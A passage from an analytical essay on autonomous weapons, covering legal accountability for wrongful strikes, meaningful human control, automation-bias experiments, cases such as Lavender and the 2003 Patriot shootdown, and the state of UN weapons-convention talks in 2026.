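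Heller is right that a responsibility gap is a weak reason to ban a weapon that would save lives. But matching the present level of accountability is a low bar, as Kunduz shows, and the comparison leaves out what happens after a mistake. An army can retrain or dismiss a gun crew that hits a hospital, but if an autonomous weapon hits one, the army must find the flaw and correct it in every copy. It may have little reason to look for the flaw if no one has to answer for the first attack.

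### Claims against states and manufacturers

A state can owe reparations even if no individual committed a crime. The International Law Commission, a body of experts that drafts rules for the United Nations, set out the general law in 2001. A state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. It must then stop the act, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make full reparation.

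The Lieber Institute article doubts that victims can attribute a weapon's unpredictable behaviour to a state if nobody specifically directed it. West's opposing view is more convincing because armed forces are part of the state, so whatever they do with their weapons is attributable to it, even when soldiers exceed their orders.

Breach is the harder part, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the duty of distinction. West follows the legal scholar Afonso Seixas-Nunes in separating a *malfunction*, an unforeseeable hardware failure, from an *error*, in which the software fails to cope with the situation. She thinks that neither is a war crime without human fault, but that a state must answer for errors because it accepted the risk of them when it deployed the weapon. That would be a fair rule, though the two categories are hard to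 separate. If a scratched lens leads the classifier to mistake a bus for a troop carrier, the failure is partly in the hardware and partly in the software.

Victims also have trouble finding a court. Most national courts will not hear a claim against a foreign state over what its armed forces did in war. In 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity from Italian lawsuits over Nazi crimes, though the crimes were not in doubt. An army can also classify the test reports that victims would need as evidence.

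Suing the manufacturer is hardly easier, at least in the United States. In 1988 the Supreme Court protected contractors who build equipment to reasonably precise specifications that the government has approved, as long as they disclose the dangers they know about. A family might argue that no specification covers what a neural network learned in training. But American courts have also refused to let people sue contractors over equipment that the armed forces used in combat.

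In the best-known case, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives of some of the passengers sued the US government and companies that had helped to build Aegis, the ship's air-defence system. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992, and no court ever decided who was at fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

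### An ambulance on the supply road

Suppose the loitering munition destroys an ambulance marked with a red cross, killing the driver, a medic and a patient. Intentionally attacking a marked medical vehicle is a war crime under the Rome Statute, so criminal liability depends mostly on what each person involved in the attack knew.

| Facts | Who may be criminally liable | Whether a state must pay |
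|---|---|---|
| **Known defect.** The commander knew that the target profile matched ambulances and that ambulances used the road. | The commander, depending on how likely a strike on an ambulance was | Yes |
| **Misuse.** A sergeant launched the munition over a town for which lawyers had not cleared it. | The sergeant, and perhaps a superior who tolerated such launches | Yes, if the launch broke the laws of war, even though the sergeant broke orders |
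| **Enemy deception.** The enemy fixed a pattern to its own ambulance so that the munition would attack it. | The enemy officer responsible | The enemy's state, and the launching state if it neglected feasible precautions |
| **Unforeseeable error.** Thorough tests had shown no problem. | Nobody | Disputed |

In the first case, the result may depend on the probability of hitting an ambulance. Suppose the munition attacks one in five of the ambulances it sees. If the commander expects one ambulance during the flight, the chance of hitting it is 20%. Launching anyway is probably reckless, but the commander is far from certain that an ambulance will be hit, so a conviction at the ICC is unlikely. If the commander expects ten ambulances, and the munition finds no real target first, the chance of a strike is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Suppose instead that the commander launches one munition a day for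 30 days, and each sees one ambulance. Each launch carries a 20% risk, but the chance of hitting at least one ambulance during the month is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. It is unclear whether a court would judge the launches separately or together. If it judged them separately, a staff could make a death almost certain without anyone having the knowledge that Article 30 requires.

Command responsibility fits only the misuse case, because the sergeant is a human subordinate. If he knew that the munition would hit ambulances in the town, he committed a crime, and a superior who should have known about such launches and did nothing may then be liable under Article 28. If the sergeant was only careless, he committed no war crime for which the superior could be liable, though the army can punish both of them for disobeying or neglecting the limits. The manufacturer would point out that the army used the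 munition where it was not meant to be used. That defence would be much weaker if the company had promised that the software would prevent it from flying there.

Deception by the enemy shifts much of the blame to the enemy but does not excuse everything the attacker does. Under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties to civilians. A commander who had already heard of the trick would have to change the profile, watch the flight or choose another weapon. If the enemy was using the ambulance to carry fighters to the front, it could lose its protection, but normally only after the enemy had ignored a warning. A munition that cannot give a warning cannot meet that condition by itself.

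No one is guilty of an unforeseeable error. Suppose the munition had passed 3,000 ambulances in tests without a false match, and then low winter sun on a wet roof produced a pattern that nobody had thought to test. A prosecutor who charged someone for that error would be looking for a scapegoat. This excuse should work only once, because after the army learns about the wet roof, the next launch in similar weather involves a known defect. For that to happen, the army has to find out what the munition hit, and somebody has to tell the other crews.

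### Blaming whoever was nearest

Courts and armies may also blame the wrong person when no one is clearly responsible. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites Elish's work on aviation accidents, in which automation had taken over more and more of the flying but responsibility stayed with the pilot.

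Self-driving cars provide a more recent example. In March 2018 a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company but charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators had found that she was looking at her phone, so she deserved some of the blame, but it is much less clear that she deserved all of the criminal liability.

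Bo expects war-crimes law to move in a similar direction. If machines carry out attacks and people only supervise them, prosecutors will more often accuse people of failing to stop an attack than of launching one. They may also rely more on whether the defendant could have foreseen the risk. That would make it possible to punish a supervisor who ignored an obvious alarm, but it could also lead to convictions of supervisors who never had a real chance to intervene.

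Suppose a corporal watches 12 munitions on 12 screens and needs three seconds to check each one. Checking all 12 takes 36 seconds, but a munition's final dive takes five. If one dives on an ambulance, the corporal will probably be looking at another screen. The officer who assigned 12 munitions to one person is a better candidate for blame, and so is the official who saw these figures and approved the arrangement. A fair inquiry would look for whoever had the information, time and authority to prevent the death, and it would often identify someone well above the corporal in the chain of command.

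### Compensation without proof of fault

Several proposals would spread responsibility more widely. Kuwali, in *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, favours a "chain of responsibility" in which manufacturers answer for defects and inadequate safeguards, programmers for algorithms that foreseeably break the law, commanders for deploying a weapon without proper control, and the state for failing to regulate or supervise. People would at least know beforehand what they have to answer for. The chain would not cover the wet roof case, because everyone in it did their job.

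A state could accept strict liability in such cases, which means paying for wrongful harm without anyone having to prove fault. There is a precedent in space law, where a 1972 treaty makes a state absolutely liable for damage on the ground caused by an object it launches into space. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada did not have to explain what had gone wrong with the satellite. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, about half of what Canada had claimed.

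Strict liability would also give armies a financial reason to reduce errors. Suppose six attacks in 1,000 hit the wrong vehicle, each of those six kills three people, and the state pays $500,000 for each death. The expected cost is 0.006 × 3 × $500,000, or $9,000 per attack. Halving the error rate would save $4,500 per attack. A rich army, however, may accept $9,000 as part of the price of an attack, so compensation cannot replace the legal limits on whom the army may attack.

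The rule could also backfire if it covered only autonomous weapons. If an army had to pay for the six vehicles its autonomous munitions wrongly hit, but not for the ten that piloted drones would wrongly hit on the same missions, it would have a reason to choose the drones. Rebecca Crootof's later proposal, in a 2022 article, avoids this problem because states would pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whatever weapon they used, and whether or not the act that caused the harm was lawful.

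The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to this, and then pay people on the other side of a war. Victims' families would still need evidence of whose weapon it was, but they would no longer have to prove how a secret classifier worked. A state that had paid could then pursue a manufacturer that hid a defect, and it would have the test reports and contract that the families lacked.

Compensation meets only part of Sparrow's demand, because relatives may also want a person to explain the death. The essay *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* argues for a mechanism to assign accountability when no individual is accountable in the ordinary way. An army could do something like this by naming a senior officer for each type of autonomous weapon, who would have to publicly explain every wrongful killing, arrange compensation and withdraw the weapon if necessary.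 The officer would need the power to refuse the weapon at the outset. It would be reasonable to expect an officer who accepted that job to resign over an unforeseeable disaster, but not to imprison the officer for it.

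## Whether human supervision restores trust

Many people would trust an autonomous weapon more if a person supervised it. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic, claims that a duty to keep human control over weapons would eliminate many of the problems with fully autonomous ones, protecting dignity, helping armies obey the law and making somebody accountable. Supervision can do this only if the supervisor knows enough to spot a mistake and has time to stop it.

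### More than pressing a button

The standard of *meaningful human control* requires people to have enough time, knowledge of a weapon and power over it for its attacks to count as theirs. UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* credits the phrase to Article 36, a British organisation.

In a background paper for diplomats in Geneva, Article 36 (2016) starts from the premise that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. Its second premise is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not really control the weapon.

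Suppose the loitering munition on the supply road sends a picture of each vehicle to a sergeant and attacks only if he presses a button. The munition is no longer an autonomous weapon, because a person approves each attack. But if the sergeant sees only a blurred grey shape, a score of 0.91 and a four-second countdown, he will approve an attack on an ambulance as readily as one on a troop carrier.

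According to Article 36, control depends on four things:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information about the aim of the attack, the weapon and the surroundings;
- human judgement at the right time, with a chance to intervene later;
- accountability for the commander and for those who make the weapon and supply the information.

The organisation does not specify how much of each is enough. It uses "meaningful" for a threshold that states still have to negotiate, so a commander could not use the list to decide whether a particular launch is acceptable.

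*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives a more exact account, adapted from a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people control their actions when those actions come from their own capacity to respond to reasons. The paper adapts this into two conditions for human control of a machine. Under the *tracking* condition, the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the *tracing* condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and accepts responsibility for it.

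One way to test tracking is to change the facts. If a school bus pulls up beside the target, the commander has a strong reason not to attack. The munition meets the tracking condition in this case if it would break off its dive. Having the sergeant press a button does not help, because he could not recognise a bus in the blurred picture either. A ship's gun that fires at missiles but not at airliners might meet the condition without anyone pressing a button.

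Tracing can fail even when many competent people are involved, if none of them understands enough to answer for the attack. For example, the engineer may know how the classifier errs but not where the army uses it, while the commander knows the road but assumes that somebody else has checked the classifier.

These conditions are a more useful test than whether a person is in the loop, because they concern what the person's presence changes. But tracking is a matter of degree, and no weapon responds to every reason a humane commander might have for holding fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions as necessary, and do not claim that a system that meets them is safe enough to use.

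### What a reviewer adds

The drone that searched an inhabited district of 1,000 people flagged 19 fighters and 49 civilians. Suppose a reviewer must approve each target, and rejects 60% of the civilians and 5% of the fighters. About 18 fighters and 20 civilians would remain. The reviewer would have spared 29 civilians, but 52% of the approved targets would still be civilians.

If the drone flags *F* fighters and *C* civilians, and the reviewer rejects a share *s* of the fighters and a share *r* of the civilians, the civilian share of approved targets is:

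*C*(1 − *r*) / (*C*(1 − *r*) + *F*(1 − *s*))

The table shows the result for better and worse reviewers, all of whom wrongly reject 5% of the fighters.

| Wrong flags rejected | Fighters approved | Civilians approved | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| 60% | 18 | 20 | 52% |
| 90% | 18 | 5 | 21% |
| 98% | 18 | 1 | 5% |

An army could truthfully announce that a human had approved each of these targets, whichever row applied. This would be reassuring only if the army also published how many wrong flags its reviewers catch. It could measure this by secretly mixing pictures of known civilians into those that reviewers see in training.

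### How readily people follow a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss something because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). Some people make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and ignore good advice because it comes from a machine.

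*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They then usually received advice, which was randomly right or wrong. They were told that it came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and that the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. Participants could then change their answer.

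People changed their answer 23% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn found that reliance on the algorithm rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, measured by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after seeing the algorithm's advice. The chance peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology, although the differences are modest.

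Many participants had good reason to change their answers, so a change isn't always a sign of bias. The advice was often right, and participants had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing. Those who got every practice round right changed their answers after the algorithm's advice only 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

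*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives a better idea of how soldiers might behave. It compared 236 West Point cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice.

Cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The totals include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and attitudes to and knowledge of AI. Cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still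 in training, while the public's rates were almost the same for both.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which probably overstates their distrust. The 45% appears to be a share of all the easier rounds with an algorithm's advice, and the advice was right in only about half of those. That would mean participants rejected about 90% of the correct advice, which suggests that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

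The cadets' results are encouraging, but they don't show that military training caused the difference. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the public had answered three years earlier. Nobody was tired or under fire. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, which matter most to someone supervising a weapon, who has to notice when it is about to make a mistake.

Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. A targeting officer may see the machine's proposal first, which makes it harder to form an independent view. Armies could copy the experiment by showing reviewers the picture before the software's label and score. This would add a few seconds per target, and armies could use the disagreements to find where the software or the reviewer needed attention.

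Better software can make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more errors from relying too much on a machine when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose a poor classifier makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 pictures and its wary reviewer catches 60 of them, leaving 40. A better classifier makes only ten mistakes, but its reviewer has grown used to approving everything and catches two, leaving eight. The army should still choose the better classifier, but it should not assume that the second reviewer provides as much protection as the first.

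### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli system that reportedly helped identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. It is a decision-support system, because people decided whether to attack. In an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. According to the investigation, the main check was whether the target was a man.

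The officers also said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found that Lavender was right in 90% of cases. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. Checking the target's sex would remove women who were listed in error, but not a male relative using a militant's old phone.

Such a check is tempting because it is fast. At 20 seconds each, ten analysts working eight hours a day could review 37,000 people in less than three days. At ten minutes each, they would need about 77 days. Fatigue also matters. Wood and Rebera suggest treating judgement as a finite resource, and an analyst may have little of it left by the sixtieth file of the day.

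The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own rules. Kahn and colleagues think the report that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 Washington Post article, they attribute how Lavender was used to the confidence levels commanders accepted.

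The public evidence is not enough to establish how long reviews took. The army could help by releasing records of how long analysts kept each file open and what else they consulted. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, longer reviews would solve only part of the problem. A commander who accepts that one target in ten will be wrong has made a decision for the whole campaign, and an individual analyst has little power to correct it.

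### What the Patriot crews could check

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had more than 20 seconds to decide, but had little chance of finding the computer's mistake. Checking the aircraft against the computer's faulty criteria for a missile only repeated that mistake. The aircraft's failure to identify itself could mean that it was an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, and the crew could not tell which.

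A fuller picture of the surrounding air traffic might have helped, but the battery could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. The crew had also trained to recognise general kinds of threat but had little practice at spotting false alarms. According to Horowitz and Kahn, established practice in Patriot units favoured the automated settings. The crew needed information that did not depend on the computer's classification, which they could not have got by looking at the same screen for longer.

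People can also be wrong when the machine's data are right. In 1988 the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* recorded Iran Air Flight 655 as climbing, but crew members reported it descending towards the ship. Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion. Misreading a display under extreme stress may explain it better than distrust of the machine, but either way the human check made the outcome worse.

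### The argument from speed

The best argument for letting a weapon attack without approval is that a human may not have time to give it. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last three kilometres to a ship in ten seconds. A swarm can also leave too little time, because it presents so many targets at once. If 30 drones will reach a base in 90 seconds and an operator needs five seconds to judge each one, the operator can approve only 18 attacks before the other 12 drones arrive. Requiring individual approval would leave the base open to any enemy who could send more drones than the operator had time to judge.

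This argument is convincing when the enemy sets the deadline and the targets are missiles or uncrewed aircraft. It is weaker when the targets might be carrying people, because acting quickly protects the base from a real threat but kills the pilots if the threat is not real. The British inquiry thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

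The argument hardly applies to the supply road. The munition can circle for two hours, so the army doesn't have to decide in five seconds unless the target is about to escape. The army might still want an autonomous munition there because the enemy is jamming its radio links, or because it has too few people to review every target, though it could address that shortage by training more reviewers.

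The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 makes a broader argument from speed. According to the Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, a new chapter foresees future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas the doctrine describes humans as initiating them now. The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them.

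A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That may be current practice, but the new chapter describes what might replace it.

If supervisors monitor attacks and can veto them, instead of having to approve each one, an attack that a distracted supervisor misses goes ahead rather than being blocked. Suppose the reviewer in the inhabited district has time to check only half of the 68 people flagged, chosen at random, and is as accurate as before. With an approval rule, the drone attacks about nine fighters and ten civilians. With a veto rule, it also attacks everyone the reviewer didn't check, for a total of about 18 fighters and 34 civilians.

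Monitoring is also hard to do well for long. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A supervisor watching a weapon that rarely errs has a similar task, which is harder if the weapon's mistaken targets look like ordinary ones.

AI can also shrink the staff who check targets. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people in an American army corps using the Maven system matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Much of the work saved was presumably searching and copying, which doesn't require a person. But unless the army keeps some of the time saved for checking targets, each of the 20 will have far more decisions to review.

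AI could instead check people's work. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might compare proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review. This would use the software's speed to find reasons to doubt a target, without letting it start an attack.

### Limits set before launch

A commander who cannot supervise a weapon in flight can still limit what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. According to *AI in Warfare & Lethal Autonomy*, a set of student slides by Sobotta (2026), the legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini discuss this as "boxed autonomy".

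Article 36 argues that, in equally complex surroundings, humans always have less control over a weapon that operates across a larger area or for a longer time. People and vehicles enter and leave in ways the commander could not foresee, and the commander's aims may change. A large area of open sea may still be easier to understand than a small but more complex area on land.

The effect of area and time can be estimated. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour use the supply road, and the munition wrongly matches one in 1,000. If *c* is the number of civilian vehicles per hour, *t* the number of hours and *f* the rate of wrong matches, the chance of at least one wrong match is:

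1 − (1 − *f*)^(*ct*)

This assumes that each vehicle is an independent trial and that the munition does not find a real target first.

| Limits | Civilian vehicles seen | Chance of at least one wrong match |
|---|---|---|
| One road, two hours | 60 | 6% |
| One road, 24 hours | 720 | 51% |
| Ten roads, 24 hours | 7,200 | 99.9% |

The software is the same in each row. The commander reduces the risk from near certainty to 6% by limiting only the area and the time. These limits work even if the enemy jams every radio link, and they give some protection against unknown flaws. If snow raised the rate of wrong matches tenfold, the two-hour flight would still pass only 60 civilian vehicles, although the chance of a wrong match would rise to about 45%.

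Limiting the type of target can help even more. A munition that attacks only military radars will ignore the vans and ambulances on the road. Limiting the number of attacks restricts the damage after something has gone wrong. A thousand identical drones with a shared flaw could make 1,000 mistakes, while a munition with one warhead can make only one. Where somebody can see the results, the army could release the drones 20 at a time, check what each group hit before sending the next, and stop after the first 20 if they hit the wrong targets.

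Limits on where and when a weapon may strike, if set before launch, do not prevent harm from later changes within them. For example, a school bus could turn onto the road after launch and be within the permitted area and time. Short flights make such surprises rarer, and a supervisor or a better sensor may catch some of the rest.

Armies may also be tempted to widen the limits. The law requires people to judge each attack, but an attack can include several strikes, and the law sets no maximum size. Article 36 fears that the use of autonomous weapons will expand the concept of an attack until one judgement covers a whole operation. A commander might approve "all enemy armour in this province for a week" as a single attack. This would satisfy a rule that a human must authorise every attack, but the commander would know almost nothing about most of the strikes. Article 36 therefore wants a new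 human judgement before a machine moves from one attack to the next. To apply that rule, states would need to agree on where an attack ends. A practical way would be to set a maximum area, duration and number of strikes for each type of weapon.

### Operators as handlers

People need to understand a system to set good limits on it, and Wood's proposal to treat operators as handlers is most useful here. Handlers would take part in training the system, try to trick or break it, and see which mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them. In the field, they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it and could refuse a strike. Afterwards, they would help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

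Wood also holds that handlers should be responsible for what the system does, as a dog handler is for a dog he chooses to unmuzzle. This would help meet the tracing condition, because at least one person near the attack would understand the weapon. Handlers gain most of their knowledge before launch, so that knowledge remains useful when the attack is too fast for anyone to supervise.

Nobody appears to have tested whether handlers make better decisions about autonomous weapons. The nine-country experiment suggests that the depth of their training would matter, because people with a moderate background in AI relied on the algorithm more than those with very little or a lot. A two-day course might therefore increase confidence more than skill, but the cadets' results give some reason to hope that longer training works better.

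Wood wants handlers to develop reliable "gut feelings" about their systems. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people can develop such intuition only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they get good feedback. A dog handler sees what the dog does every time, but a crew may never learn whether their munition hit a troop carrier or a van, so their confidence could grow without their judgement improving. Armies would have to provide the feedback in other ways, such as replaying recorded flights in which investigators had identified each vehicle.

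Wood acknowledges that handlers may also grow too fond of their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot, which defeats the purpose of sending a robot.

It would also be unfair to hold handlers responsible for a flaw introduced by a new version of the software that they had no chance to learn. They could reasonably answer for launching in conditions they knew to be unsafe, but only if they could refuse without being punished. They would also need time with each new version before using it in combat, which an army that updates its software every month may be reluctant to give them.

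## What states have agreed and what they dispute

An army that limits where, when and what its munitions may attack can remove those limits at any time. Governments have been discussing common rules in Geneva since 2014. By late 2026 they had agreed on a working definition of an autonomous weapon and on the need for human judgement and control, but not on whether to write a treaty.

### How the weapons convention works

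The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. Most of its rules are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols of its choice. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want another protocol of this kind.

The members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any member objects. A government can block a protocol that it would never have to join. It may want to do so because a rule that most states accept can embarrass those that reject it and make their weapons harder to sell. In September 2026, India warned against stigmatising new technologies, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

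Members must also agree on procedure by consensus. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia refused to confirm the rules for that year's meeting without new restrictions on observers, so the members had to meet informally. Requiring consensus has the advantage of keeping the major military powers in the talks.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* traces the process back to 2013, when member states asked for informal meetings of experts, held in each of the next three years. A formal group of government experts then took over and agreed on 11 guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the member states told the group to draw up "elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, so the elements could end up in a treaty, a political declaration or guidance. The group met formally for 30 days over three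 years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

### What the experts agreed

The wording changed considerably in the last months, and some of it changed in the last two days. The table compares the draft of 18 December 2025 by the CCW GGE on LAWS with what is known of the adopted report. What is known comes from the chair's summary, delegates' statements in the same UN transcript, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

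| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Nobody may use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects. References to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability are gone |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control", partly through limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Control and human judgement, which people may exercise directly or indirectly |
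| Changes to the weapon | It may not significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, and states should review major modifications | France and the United States want more work on reviews of modified weapons, and France also on changes a weapon makes to its own parameters |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making, buying or passing on weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The paragraph is gone |
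| Accountability | States and individuals remain responsible and cannot transfer responsibility to machines | Measures on responsibility remain, but France wants more work on putting accountability into practice |
| Ethics | Commanders give due regard to ethical considerations | The reference is gone |

The group removed the requirements on predictability very late in the negotiations. According to a United Nations transcript, on the afternoon of 3 September Peru praised a draft that required weapons to be reliable, predictable and traceable, while Chile regretted that "explainable" was no longer on the list. The next night the group adopted a report without any of these words. Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

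Some delegations objected that the words were not agreed legal terms with a shared meaning. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained their position in remarks recorded in another transcript from that day, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The objection was reasonable, because predictability has several meanings, but the experts could have resolved this by choosing one.

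The remaining text is vague about who has to understand the weapon. The December draft called for commanders and operators to understand its capabilities and limitations. In den Bosch said that understanding is difficult to ensure, so he had changed the text to ensure only that people *can* understand. An army could meet that standard by issuing a good manual, even if its crews never read it. The words "directly or indirectly" are just as vague. They could cover both a commander who sends a munition down one road for two hours and one who approves attacks on all enemy armour in a province for a week.

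In den Bosch removed the paragraph on manufacture and left the matter to future negotiations because of a dispute over whether to use "shall" or "should". He said that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Austria, Brazil, Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines regretted the removal.

The report is not binding. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said before the adoption that the elements create no new obligations and that "must" refers only to duties each state already has. Türkiye also denied that the elements set legal standards for human control beyond existing law.

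### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh opened on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency that cites Reuters. Campaigners wanted the members to finish a protocol within a year.

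*UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that Russian objections over procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled early in the week. The members never formally reviewed the convention, and the talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that the members agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*).

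Under the new mandate, the experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 they are to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

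The change of verb lets a government take part for two years without accepting that the result will be a treaty. It may matter little to the drafting, since the experts can write the same sentences either way. If the members still decide by consensus in 2028, the states that blocked negotiations this time can block a protocol then.

### Counting the supporters

Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) reports that the number of states willing to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 in one week in March. By September there were 76, including 70 members of the convention. In November the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states in favour of a treaty.

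The largest figure, 163 states, comes from a resolution approved in October by the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call by those states to negotiate an instrument, according to a second report from Anews. This doesn't mean that all 163 want a binding protocol now, because an "instrument" need not be binding and voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than opening treaty talks does. The General Assembly's resolution of the previous year gave both sides some support. It reaffirmed that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but recognised that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

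One way for supporters to get around a blocked conference is Article 8 of the convention, which Panama suggested exploring. It lets a majority of members require a conference on a new protocol. A majority is 65, and 70 members supported negotiations in September. But under the article, such a conference adopts protocols the same way states adopted the convention, which was by consensus, so an objector could probably still block the final text.

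The other route is through the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, but the Assembly adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to three. Russia never joined it and the United States never ratified it. In the 1990s, some states left the weapons convention's talks to ban anti-personnel mines without the major powers. The resulting treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of mines, but in 2025 five European states that border Russia announced they were leaving it. South Africa, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, also warns against moving the talks elsewhere, arguing that a treaty needs to include states with different security interests.

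### What each side wants

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. In a working paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) proposes that the remaining weapons attack only objects that are military by nature. This rule would allow munitions that hunt radars. It would probably also allow a munition that attacks only tanks, because its target profile describes a vehicle, even though there are soldiers inside. It would prohibit a target profile for pickup trucks, since a pickup is military only while soldiers use it. The ICRC wanted negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027.

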